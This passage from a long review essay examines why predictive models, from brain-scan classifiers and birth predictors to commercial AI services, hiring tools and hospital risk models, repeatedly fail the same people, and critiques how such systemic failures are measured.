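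Better questions did not clearly reduce the share of parents the model missed. The table shows that the survey model gave far fewer false alarms than the register model but missed almost the same share of people who had a child. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different birth rates and the teams chose their own cut-offs. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data, so the two sources hold some different information.

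Newer kinds of model did not help in PreFer either. One team turned the register data into written biographies and trained a language model on them. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes the team's production of over 100 million biographies, each about three pages long, for 4 million people. The language model scored 0.57, slightly below the best conventional model.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a language model, trained on the German survey histories of about 65,000 people to predict the next event in a person's life. The model predicted the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional method, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. Every method did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together. Even at the hardest ages, the language model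 got both right about a quarter of the time, while the older methods fell below 10%. So when several similar methods fail, some of the error that looks irreducible may be learning error. But the next event is often only a short time away, and predicting it is a different task from predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead.

### How many births chance would hide

Sivak and colleagues could also estimate how many of the missed births no model could have predicted, because medical research has measured some of the chance involved in having a child. They built an artificial population with the ages, partners and plans of real survey respondents. In the simulation, everyone who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive every month, and known rates for each age set the odds of conceiving and of the pregnancy leading to a birth. Some couples who did not want a child also had one, to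 represent failed contraception. The researchers then fitted a model using everything that mattered in this population except the random draws.

That model still missed between 2% and 17% of the people who had a child, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best model of real survey data missed 34%, so chance in conception and pregnancy could account for between a small part and half of those misses. The true share may be higher, because the simulation leaves out separations, job losses and other events that change people's plans.

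The best register model also identified a smaller share of the parents whose children were born later in the three years. People who were still far from having a child in 2020 had left fewer signs of it in that year's records. As with Bella, a longer gap between the last record and the outcome leaves more time for events that no record contains.

Some of the parents the models missed may still belong to a group that an auditor could identify in advance as hard to predict. Sivak and colleagues mention that the registers more often lack information on migrants, such as their education, which would make their births harder to predict. They do not report how often the models failed for migrants and for other residents. An auditor with access to the registers could compare the two rates. If the models failed more often for migrants, filling the gaps in their records would be an obvious first remedy.

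## Brain scans: participants misclassified again and again, and what they share

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, used brain scans to predict cognitive scores and studied the people whose scores their models repeatedly got wrong. They tested whether the failures were consistent, whether the pattern carried over to other samples, and what these people had in common. They concluded that the models had partly learned the social and clinical profiles typical of high and low scorers, and failed for people who did not fit them.

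### Predicting test scores from brain activity

The main sample was 129 people who had brain scans at Yale University and then took cognitive tests. Many had psychiatric diagnoses because the researchers recruited partly through clinics. The researchers divided the brain into 268 regions and measured how closely the activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which is called functional connectivity. Each scan yields 35,778 of these correlations, one for each pair, known as connections.

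The models classified people as high or low scorers on 16 cognitive measures, including vocabulary, memory and reasoning. A high score was at least a third of a standard deviation above the test's published average, and a low score was at least that far below it. The researchers left out anyone in between.

To classify one person, they trained a model on the others. They selected the connections that correlated with the test score, summed the positively and negatively correlated ones separately, and fitted a simple classifier to the two sums. They did this 100 times per person. Each time, they balanced high and low scorers by training on everyone available from the smaller class and an equal number chosen at random from the larger one.

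The models beat chance on 14 of the 16 measures. Average accuracy was 68% with the best type of scan for each measure, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The same people failed each time

Misclassification frequency is the share of the 100 runs in which the models misclassify a person. It resembles instance hardness, but averages over retrained versions of one algorithm instead of over different algorithms.

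For most measures, the frequencies formed a U shape. The models classified most people correctly nearly every time and a smaller group wrongly nearly every time. When Greene and colleagues shuffled the high and low labels among the participants and repeated the procedure, the frequencies formed a bell shape around 0.5.

The comparison shows that the real predictions were not random guesses, but it exaggerates the contrast because the researchers reshuffled the labels for every run. Someone who gets a new random label each time will be misclassified in about half of the runs, whatever the models predict. In the real data, each person keeps one label and the training sets overlap, so a stable model will be right about that person nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. A fairer comparison would shuffle the labels once and keep them for all 100 runs, and some people would probably still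 be misclassified in most runs.

Other checks give better evidence that the failures were not random. Each participant had eight scans, two at rest and six during activities such as a memory task or watching a film. For 15 of the 16 measures, the models tended to misclassify the same people from different scans. Two other algorithms and a finer map of the brain gave similar results. A glitch in one scan or a quirk of one algorithm therefore cannot explain most of the failures.

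The models also tended to misclassify the same people on tests with similar scores. For each pair of measures, the researchers calculated how closely the scores agreed and how closely the misclassification frequencies agreed. Across all pairs, the two kinds of agreement had a rank correlation of 0.49. A few lucky guesses on one test would not produce this pattern, but a bad night's sleep could, because participants took the tests in the same session.

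### Models trained on the misclassified

Greene and colleagues then used two outside samples: 163 people from a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and 664 from the Human Connectome Project, which recruited healthy adults from families with twins. The Yale and UCLA studies had three cognitive measures in common. For each measure, the researchers trained separate models on everyone in one sample, on the correctly classified people only, and on the misclassified people only. They then applied these models to the other sample:

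| Training group in one sample | Accuracy on correctly classified people in the other sample | Accuracy on misclassified people in the other sample |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Above chance | Below chance |
| Correctly classified | Above chance | Below chance |
| Misclassified | Below chance | Above chance |

The models trained on misclassified participants had learned roughly the opposite rule. When Greene and colleagues swapped the two sums of connections before applying a model from one group to the other, average accuracy was 64% between Yale and UCLA and 76% between Yale and the Human Connectome Project. They concluded that connections associated with high scores in one group are associated with low scores in the other, although they found no consistent difference in connectivity between the two groups.

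However, this way of forming the groups would produce the reversal even if the failures were random. Suppose a brain measure predicts the right label for 70 of 100 people in each of two samples. Among the other 30, everyone with a high measure has a low score, and everyone with a low measure has a high score. A model trained on the 30 from the first sample will learn that a high measure means a low score. In the second sample, it will be right about the 30 people the ordinary model gets wrong and wrong about the other 70. This reproduces every entry in the table without assuming anything unusual about the misclassified people.

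Models trained on everyone in one sample beat chance on everyone in the other, so the link between scans and scores was not peculiar to one study. Separate models for the two groups were even more accurate, but nobody could use them for a new person, because choosing the right one requires knowing whether the ordinary model will fail, and that depends on the score it is meant to predict. The portfolios of recidivism models had the same problem.

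### Who was misclassified

To describe the misclassified people, the researchers compared misclassification frequency with 15 features, including age, education, psychiatric symptoms and head movement in the scanner. They did this separately for the tests on which a person had scored low and those on which the person had scored high. Four features had these rank correlations with misclassification frequency:

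| Feature | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | +0.32 | −0.33 |
| Age | −0.38 | +0.32 |
| Head movement | −0.40 | +0.48 |
| Overall cognitive ability | +0.31 | −0.45 |

The models misclassified low scorers more often when they had more education (a correlation of +0.32) and high scorers more often when they had less (−0.33). If the researchers had pooled the two kinds of error, these correlations would have roughly cancelled out, and education would have seemed irrelevant.

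The pattern was similar for race, although the models had no information about it. The models tended to misclassify high scorers who did not identify as white, and low scorers who did. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, found a comparable pattern in 5,351 American children. Their models underestimated cognitive scores more for African American children than for white children with similar scores. Training on African American participants alone improved the predictions for that group, but the predictions were still less accurate than for white participants.

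Errors can also be larger for one group because its behaviour varies more. *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models* (Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation where two groups had the same relationship between brain and behaviour. Greater variation alone would not make a model overestimate one group and underestimate the other, so separating errors by direction helps here too.

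The profile of misclassified participants varied with the sample. In the Human Connectome Project, education and race were again related to misclassification. In the UCLA sample, which included many people with mental illness, symptoms and psychiatric medication were related to it.

These findings fit the researchers' explanation, but a model that tracked only ability could produce much of the same profile. Suppose a scan measured ability perfectly, and a capable graduate did badly on a test because of a headache. The model would predict a high score, the label would be low, and the graduate would count as a misclassified well-educated person.

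An auditor also cannot use the profile to identify people in advance, because it combines education with the score that the models are trying to predict. An auditor looking for a blind spot would start from the prediction, as in the test for the recidivism profile. The auditor would check whether, among people predicted to score high, those with less education do so as often as the others. If they do, education does not mark a blind spot, even if the models miss many high scorers with little education.

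Greene and colleagues checked whether the models reflected anything besides social and clinical features. In most cases, the connections were still related to the test score after the researchers controlled for those features. The features also helped explain the connections when the score was already in the analysis. This supports their claim that the models had learned a mixture of the score and the features.

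### Removing the social pattern from the training data

A more direct test is to train models on people among whom the social pattern is weak. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, 2026) did this with scans and IQ scores from American children aged 9 and 10. Socioeconomic status, measured by the opportunities in a child's neighbourhood, correlated with IQ at 0.31 in the whole sample but only 0.08 among the most advantaged children.

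Models trained on 579 children from the full range of neighbourhoods predicted other children's IQ scores with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation fell to 0.01 when all 579 training children came from advantaged neighbourhoods, although the researchers had matched the two groups on IQ. Even the models trained on the full range predicted socioeconomic status better than IQ, their only training target. Marek calls this shortcut learning, meaning that a model predicts its target through something correlated with it.

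This is the best evidence so far for the explanation that Greene and colleagues proposed, but it does not show that social background explains the whole link between scans and IQ. In a larger analysis, statistically removing socioeconomic status from the IQ scores lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.23, still well above zero. Models trained only on children from poorer neighbourhoods reached 0.30, which is hard to explain by social background alone because these children's backgrounds varied less.

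It is also unclear how social background shows up in a brain scan. Marek suggests that poor sleep and stress may be responsible. In *IQ's link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage*, Mesa (2026) quotes Russ Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist not involved in the study, who says the study "raises as many questions as it answers." Poldrack thinks some of the pattern may reflect a temporary state. In repeated scans of his own brain, similar regions changed depending on whether he had drunk caffeine.

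Some features linked to errors are not social. In *How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined predictions of more than 100 behavioural measures in three groups of children and young adults. The features most consistently related to the errors were head movement, the size and shape of the head, and sex or gender.

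### Unreliable and biased tests

All the runs, scans and algorithms used the same test scores, so repeating the predictions could not reveal a faulty score. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) studied how much unreliable scores weaken predictions. Reliability is how consistently a test ranks people when they retake it, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. When the researchers added noise to scores to lower their reliability from about 0.9 to 0.6, the models explained half as much of the variation in scores. The median reliability of 36 behavioural measures from the Human Connectome Project was 0.63.

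An unreliable test can give people the wrong label. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and people take a test twice, each time getting a high or low label by the cut-offs that Greene and colleagues used. With a reliability of 0.6, about 18% of those labelled both times would get opposite labels. Unreliable tests could account for a good part of the failures in the Yale sample.

Measurement error in the test scores is a less likely explanation in the Human Connectome Project, where Greene and colleagues predicted scores that combine several tests. One of these scores, which mostly reflects vocabulary and reading, has a reliability of 0.86 according to Gell and colleagues. At that reliability, only about 4% of people would switch labels on a second test, yet about 27% of the balanced training sample for this score (62 of 230 people) were in the misclassified group. Most of the misclassified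 people would therefore probably keep their labels. The scans may contain too little information about the scores, which would make these errors irreducible for any model that uses only scans.

A biased test is harder to detect, because it can give the same wrong result every time. If a vocabulary test underestimates people who grew up speaking another language, it will probably do so again when they retake it, and in any other sample that takes it. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A test may also measure different skills in different groups. They cite evidence that how fast native English speakers can silently repeat words correlates with how many they remember, and that this correlation is much weaker among native Mandarin speakers. To check for such problems, researchers would need evidence from outside the test, such as how well people do tasks at work that require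 the same ability.

### Small samples and a follow-up in psychosis

For two of the measures shared with UCLA, only 18 misclassified people from Yale were available for training. With 35,778 connections, chance alone would produce about 1,800 correlations that pass the usual significance test. The researchers used only the 1,000 strongest, so many of those could have been accidental. The corresponding groups from the Human Connectome Project were larger, at 62 and 134 people.

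Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, argue that reliable links between brain measures and behaviour need far larger samples. Greene and colleagues reply that this concern applies to correlations within one sample, while they tested predictions on people outside the training data. This reasonably defends the predictions, but not the profile, which rests on correlations within one sample. Even if all 129 people contributed to the correlation of 0.32 between education and misclassification among low scorers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.47.

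The closest follow-up also found that models consistently misclassified some people, but it found only weak signs of a social pattern. In *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis*, O'Neill, Pax and colleagues (2025) used brain scans from 92 people in the early years of a psychotic illness to predict three cognitive scores. Depending on the score, 32% to 38% of the patients were each misclassified in more than half of 100 runs.

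The researchers then compared misclassification with eight features, separately for high and low scorers. Low scorers were misclassified more often if their parents had higher socioeconomic status, and high scorers if they had taken antipsychotic drugs for longer. Both links fit the idea that misclassified people defy a pattern, but they were weak (p = 0.017 and p = 0.033). With eight features and two groups, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 for each cognitive score. Age, race and head movement, which all mattered at Yale, showed no clear link.

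O'Neill and colleagues also tried reversing their model, which they had trained on correctly classified patients. Its original predictions for misclassified patients had a correlation of −0.62 with those patients' scores on one measure. Reversing the signs of the sums of connections changed the correlation to +0.62. Because reversing the signs always has this effect, the result is not further evidence that the misclassified patients' brains work differently.

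### Using the same checks on the recidivism data

An auditor could apply four parts of this work to the 203 uncovered defendants. The first is to retrain the 61 models many times on different subsamples and record how often each defendant is uncovered. A defendant who is uncovered in only half of the runs may be among the 203 because of which other defendants were in the training data.

The second is a comparison with shuffled outcomes. For each shuffle, the auditor retrains all the models on the same shuffled outcomes and draws up a profile. Repeating this many times would show how striking a profile the procedure tends to find when the features have no real connection with re-offending. If shuffled data often gave a group as heavily weighted towards defendants under 25 as the real one, the auditor should not treat youth as a finding.

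The auditor could test a profile found in Broward County on defendants in another county. This would be a stronger check than splitting the Broward County data in two, because both halves share a police force, courts and record-matching errors.

The auditor should profile re-offenders with low scores separately from non-re-offenders with high scores. The uncovered group contains no non-re-offenders with high scores, so the auditor cannot use it to check whether the models overestimate young defendants' risk.

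## Commercial AI products: people failed by every system

Commercial products have users who depend on them, unlike the brain-scan models and the 61 recidivism models. If three companies sell speech recognition and none of their systems can recognize a caller's speech, the caller has no alternative.

### The failure matrix

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, count the people failed by every system with a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system misclassified or rejected the person and 0 otherwise. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. For yes/no predictions, the people with such rows are the uncovered group of an ensemble of every system they could have used.

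In their example, three companies each consider the same ten good candidates and wrongly reject two, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two have no chance of a job. If each company rejects a different pair, six people get one rejection each, and all ten are still accepted by at least two companies. An auditor who examined the companies one at a time would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

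### Three systems for each task

Toups and colleagues applied this to an existing audit, which had sent the same eleven datasets to commercial services each year from 2020 to 2022. Three services competed on each task: Google, Microsoft and Face++ at recognising emotions in faces, Google, Microsoft and IBM at recognising spoken commands, and Google, Amazon and Baidu at judging whether a text is positive or negative. Four of the datasets show the range of results:

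| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET | Emotions in faces | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| DIGIT | Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| WAIMAI | Positive or negative texts | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| FLUENT | Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% |

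The last column is the independence baseline, the rate of systemic failure expected if the three systems erred independently of one another. It is the product of their error rates. For DIGIT, 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 is about 0.027, and the observed rate is nearly five times that. The observed rate was above the baseline in all eleven datasets.

When the most accurate system fails a user, the other systems are more likely to fail that user too than when a less accurate system does. On DIGIT, the other two systems also failed on 59% of the recordings that the best system got wrong, but on only 27% of those that the worst system got wrong. Toups and colleagues found the same pattern across the datasets and call it leader following. Much of the pattern arises because the best system makes fewer errors, so the failures shared by all three systems make up a larger fraction of its total. Still, someone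 for whom the best product fails will often gain nothing by switching.

Each row of the matrix is a single recording, photograph or text, so these rates do not give the share of customers whom every product fails. A caller, for example, can repeat a word that the system misheard. Some of the shared failures may also come from wrong labels, as in the benchmarks described earlier. The rates are for the services as they were in 2020 to 2022, so they are not a guide to what the same companies sell now.

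### Where the improvements went

The audit covered three years, so Toups and colleagues could check whether improvements to a product helped the people whom every product had failed. They took each case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, both competitors had also failed on 27% of the cases the system could have corrected, but on only about 10% of the cases it did correct.

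Amazon's system improved by 2.5 percentage points on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but the number of systemic failures did not change. It got 78 texts right that all three systems had misjudged, and began to misjudge 78 others that both competitors already had wrong.

This can happen without a company neglecting anyone. When only one system gets a case wrong, the cause is often a quirk of that system, which retraining may remove. When all three get it wrong, the recording may be noisy or the label faulty, and an ordinary update will not fix either. When systems got worse, their new errors fell disproportionately on cases their competitors already got wrong.

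### Skin lesions

Shared failures do more harm in medicine. Toups and colleagues repeated the count on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsy results as the labels. Two well-known models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged whether each lesion was malignant.

Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger for the dermatologists than for the models. Both dermatologists misjudged 155 of the lesions, or 24%. Their average error rate was about 35%, so independent errors would have coincided on at most 12%.

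The share of lesions that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

If the three skin-tone groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 219 photographs, and 8.2 points is about 18 photographs. Chance would rarely move the figure for a group that size by more than three or four points. The result for light skin is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the result for dark skin is probably not due to chance.

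This result covers only two models, and another two might not show it. It also doesn't show which kind of mistake the models shared, which would matter a great deal to a patient. Toups and colleagues left a third model out of the main analysis because it called almost every lesion benign. Two models with a milder bias of that kind would miss some of the same malignant lesions, while two with the opposite bias would raise false alarms on some of the same benign ones.

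### Hard cases

Systems may fail together because some cases are hard for any system. For one of the face datasets, ten people labelled each photograph, and the majority vote became the label. The more the ten disagreed, the more often all three commercial systems failed. But even on photographs where all ten agreed, the systems failed together more often than the baseline, so ambiguity that people can see explains only part of the pattern.

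The skin lesion results support the same conclusion. On the 356 lesions that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models erred together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. On the 155 that both dermatologists misjudged, the models erred together more often than independence would predict. Toups and colleagues were puzzled that the models were also right together more often on those 155. But with two models whose individual error rates stay the same, every extra case that both get wrong must be matched by an extra case that both get right.

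To see how much difficulty could explain, Toups and colleagues replaced the single baseline with one that has two kinds of case. A fraction α of the cases is hard, and the rest are easy. A system with overall error rate f has these rates on the two kinds:

hard cases: (1 + Δ) · f

easy cases: (1 − αΔ/(1 − α)) · f

The second formula keeps the overall error rate at f. Errors are independent within the hard cases and within the easy ones. Suppose three systems each have an error rate of 20%, a quarter of the cases are hard, and Δ is 2.5. Each system then gets 70% of the hard cases and about 3% of the easy ones wrong. All three are wrong on 0.25 × 0.7³, or 8.6% of all cases, while the simple baseline gives 0.2³, or 0.8%. Uneven difficulty makes systemic failures more than ten times as common here, although the systems have nothing in common.

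Values close to these fitted the commercial data best. Typically, about a quarter of the cases had to be about 3.5 times as hard as average. Toups and colleagues consider that extreme, and take it as a sign that difficulty is only a partial explanation. It does not look extreme compared with the 64 datasets of Smith and colleagues, where some cases were also much harder than others. The two-kind model cannot show why a case is hard. Every system might fail on a recording because of background noise, or because all three companies trained on speakers with other accents.

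### Shared data and shared models

Toups and colleagues could not test the second possibility because companies rarely disclose what their products have in common. Some of the same researchers had tested it in the laboratory. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems will fail the same people more often if they share components such as training data.

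One experiment used American census records. One model predicted whether a person had a job, another how their income compared with the poverty threshold, and a third whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the models in two ways, either all on the same people or each on its own sample of the same size. They then divided the rate of systemic failure by the product of the models' error rates, so a ratio of 1 meant that systemic failure was as common as it would be if the models' errors were independent.

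Across this and two other datasets, sharing the training data generally raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates, so an auditor looking only at accuracy would have missed the effect. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every model, so small changes in their number move the ratio a lot. In the census data, the failures were concentrated on individuals much more than on racial groups, so a comparison by race would have shown little.

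Sharing a foundation model had a less predictable effect. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models trained only on those photographs failed together more than the ones built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what they had predicted. Two products built on the same foundation model will therefore not necessarily fail the same people. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

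Models from separate developers can also share a fault that comes from the world their data describe. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), structural biases can make all equally good models rate some qualified people as risky. More models of the same quality would not help those people.

### Whether independence is a fair baseline

Toups and colleagues anticipate the objection that some cases are simply harder than others. They reply that difficulty depends on the observer. A case that is hard for one type of model may be easy for another, or for a person, so a baseline that corrected for difficulty would have to adopt a particular observer's view of it. To stay neutral, they chose a baseline that assumes models fail independently.

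But independence is not a neutral baseline, because it assumes every case is equally hard. In the earlier example of 100 people with a true risk of 0.3, two models that both score everyone at 0.3 would be wrong about the same 30 people. If their errors were independent, we would expect only nine shared errors, but the other 21 are not evidence of a fault.

Toups and colleagues' stronger argument is that the cause makes no difference to the person. Someone whom no voice assistant understands is shut out whether the cause is a rare accent or a dataset the assistants share. They are right, and this is a reason to report the systemic failure rate itself, which measures the harm without a baseline. Researchers need a baseline only to find out whether the systems share a fault, and that baseline has to account for how difficult each case is.

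### Language models with the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public benchmark collection. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

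Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with about two for a shared developer. More accurate models may therefore give a user less independent opinions than weaker models would, even when they come from different companies.

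Shared errors also weaken any check of one model by another, including the checks of answer keys described earlier. When Kim and colleagues used strong models to grade weaker ones, the graders overstated the weaker models' accuracy because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves.

The 33% baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, which is seldom true. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

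That does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the collection shares a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, so the baseline will predict that the models fail on them together. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed almost independent when analysed by themselves, but their similarity became visible once the researchers added other types of model and some artificial ones whose successes were random.

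They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of results look independent. They advise deciding beforehand, on theoretical grounds, which causes of agreement count as expected, and then reporting the result under several reasonable baselines. On the second leaderboard, the models formed two clusters, which matched developers and model families better than any subject the models were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that those models do share something beyond the difficulty of the questions.

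An auditor who measures difficulty by counting the models that fail makes the same mistake. The people no model predicts well are then the hardest cases by definition, so the audit can never reveal a fault the models share. The judgements of the ten people who labelled each face and of the two dermatologists are more useful for measuring difficulty because they come from outside the ensemble.

Models can make similar errors and still leave few people without one that works. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person. However, a person escapes systemic failure if just one of the 50 models works for them, and few people have 50 products to choose from.

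### One vendor and 156 employers

Hiring is where researchers have worried most about rejection by every system. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, using 20 language models to score 60 résumés. Each firm interviewed its top quarter. If the firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models, about 20% got none, even when each firm used a different model. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for it.

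Data on real decisions became available in 2026, when *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, the vendor trained a model to tell the employer's current staff from random players. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

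Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If every position turned down 42% of applicants independently, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline based on each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was above it for every number of applications.

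Some correlation was built in because the vendor kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, and 12 of the games were the same for all positions. One bad session could therefore count against an applicant with every employer they applied to through the vendor during that time. The data don't show whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well, so these systemic rejections were not necessarily errors.

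For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which others had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections by every firm were about as common as they would be if the firms' decisions were independent. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore come from screening by a single vendor. But the experiment's designers had made the fictitious applicants equally appealing apart from traits such as race, sex and age, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and 108 separate human recruiters would probably agree about many of them.

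A simulation gives a better idea of how far the vendor's models agreed. The company ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, so the uncovered group was empty. But real applicants don't apply for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared other applicants with the ones they had actually faced. Under that limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

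Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that we can learn little from these counts about who ends up without work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. Sharing an algorithm also need not worsen any particular person's prospects. With three candidates, two jobs and rankings drawn at random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way.

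In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. Applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse because the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired than when each firm used a recent model from a different company.

The objection is a good one for jobs, university places and anything else in fixed supply. It also applies to the example of the ten candidates, who can all find work only if the companies have enough vacancies. It does not apply to speech recognition or the diagnosis of skin cancer. A system can get better at recognizing one caller's speech without getting worse at recognizing another's, so someone could in principle prevent every systemic failure in these areas. Since no company sees its competitors' results,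 finding those failures would require some form of monitoring across companies.

### Averaging several systems

An obvious remedy is to combine the systems. Hedden and Raghavan point out that one algorithm built from many can do at least as well as those algorithms used separately, though they doubt whether this is practical. Averaging helps only where the systems disagree, because if they all put a person on the wrong side of the cut-off, the average does too.

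The gains can also go to people who were already better served. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) averaged the predictions of ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting points and training order. Averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points when the task was to tell whether a face belonged to someone aged 40 or over. It also widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by 1.7 points, because the rate rose for men and stayed the same for women.

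The networks' predictions varied more for one group than for the other, so averaging them helped that group more. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this explanation with pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input showed the same picture twice for one group and two different pictures of the same type of garment for the other, so networks could learn to rely on different parts of the second group's inputs. Only the second group gained from averaging.

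On some tasks the gap narrowed, and on a set of chest X-rays the changes were small. Where the gap widened, the researchers could bring it back to the level of a single network by giving each group its own cut-off, without losing the added accuracy. Lowering a group's cut-off can also help a person whom every network narrowly missed, which averaging cannot do, but it causes more false alarms for others in the group.

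## Hospital risk models: searching for badly served patients directly

Averaging and audits based on an uncovered group both need several systems, but a hospital often has only one model for a task. An auditor can still look for patients whom that model serves badly by searching its errors for groups of patients with something in common.

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes AFISP, a method of searching directly for patients a model serves badly. The researchers, who included US Food and Drug Administration staff, tried it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, meaning that they die in hospital, go to intensive care unexpectedly or stay there for a long time. They built the model to resemble a warning system that reduced deaths at 19 hospitals, so their results do not apply to the original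 system. They trained the model on patients from one hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 admissions to five hospitals in the same network.

### How AFISP finds a group

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The model's AUROC for all patients was 0.986, so it ranked about 1.4% of such pairs in the wrong order.

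AFISP starts from a list of features that could define a group. The researchers chose 91, including more than 80 other illnesses, age, sex, the size of the hospital and the circumstances of admission. The software estimates each patient's expected loss, which is the average error for patients with the same features. It then finds the share α of patients for whom the expected loss is highest. With W for the chosen features, it looks for the set S that gives

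max E[loss | W ∈ S], where P(W ∈ S) = α

Expected loss averages over similar patients, so one patient's unlikely outcome has little effect on who is in the set. Membership in an uncovered group, by contrast, depends on each person's own outcome.

The researchers repeated this for smaller and smaller values of α, in what they call a stability analysis. In the worst 5% of patients, the AUROC was 0.919. If it had stayed near 0.986, they would have had no sign of a badly served group among those that the 91 features could define. They set the minimum acceptable AUROC at 0.944, the result of a second model that stood in for a hospital's existing one. The worst 10% of patients was the largest subset with an AUROC below that minimum.

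A hospital needs a description of the worst 10% rather than a list of about 6,000 patients. The researchers therefore used SIRUS, a method that extracts short if-then rules from a random forest, to distinguish these patients from everyone else. They allowed at most three features per rule and kept only rules that appeared in at least 2.2% of the trees, because a rule that depends on a few unusual patients seldom recurs.

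Each rule then had to pass two filters. First, the model's AUROC on the patients who matched the rule had to be significantly below 0.944, after correcting for the number of rules tested. Second, those patients' average expected loss had to be at least 0.4 standard deviations higher than other patients'. This difference in averages, measured in standard deviations, is an effect size called Cohen's d.

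Thirteen subgroups passed, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.93. Five of them show the range:

| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60,998 | 0.986 (0.985–0.987) |
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
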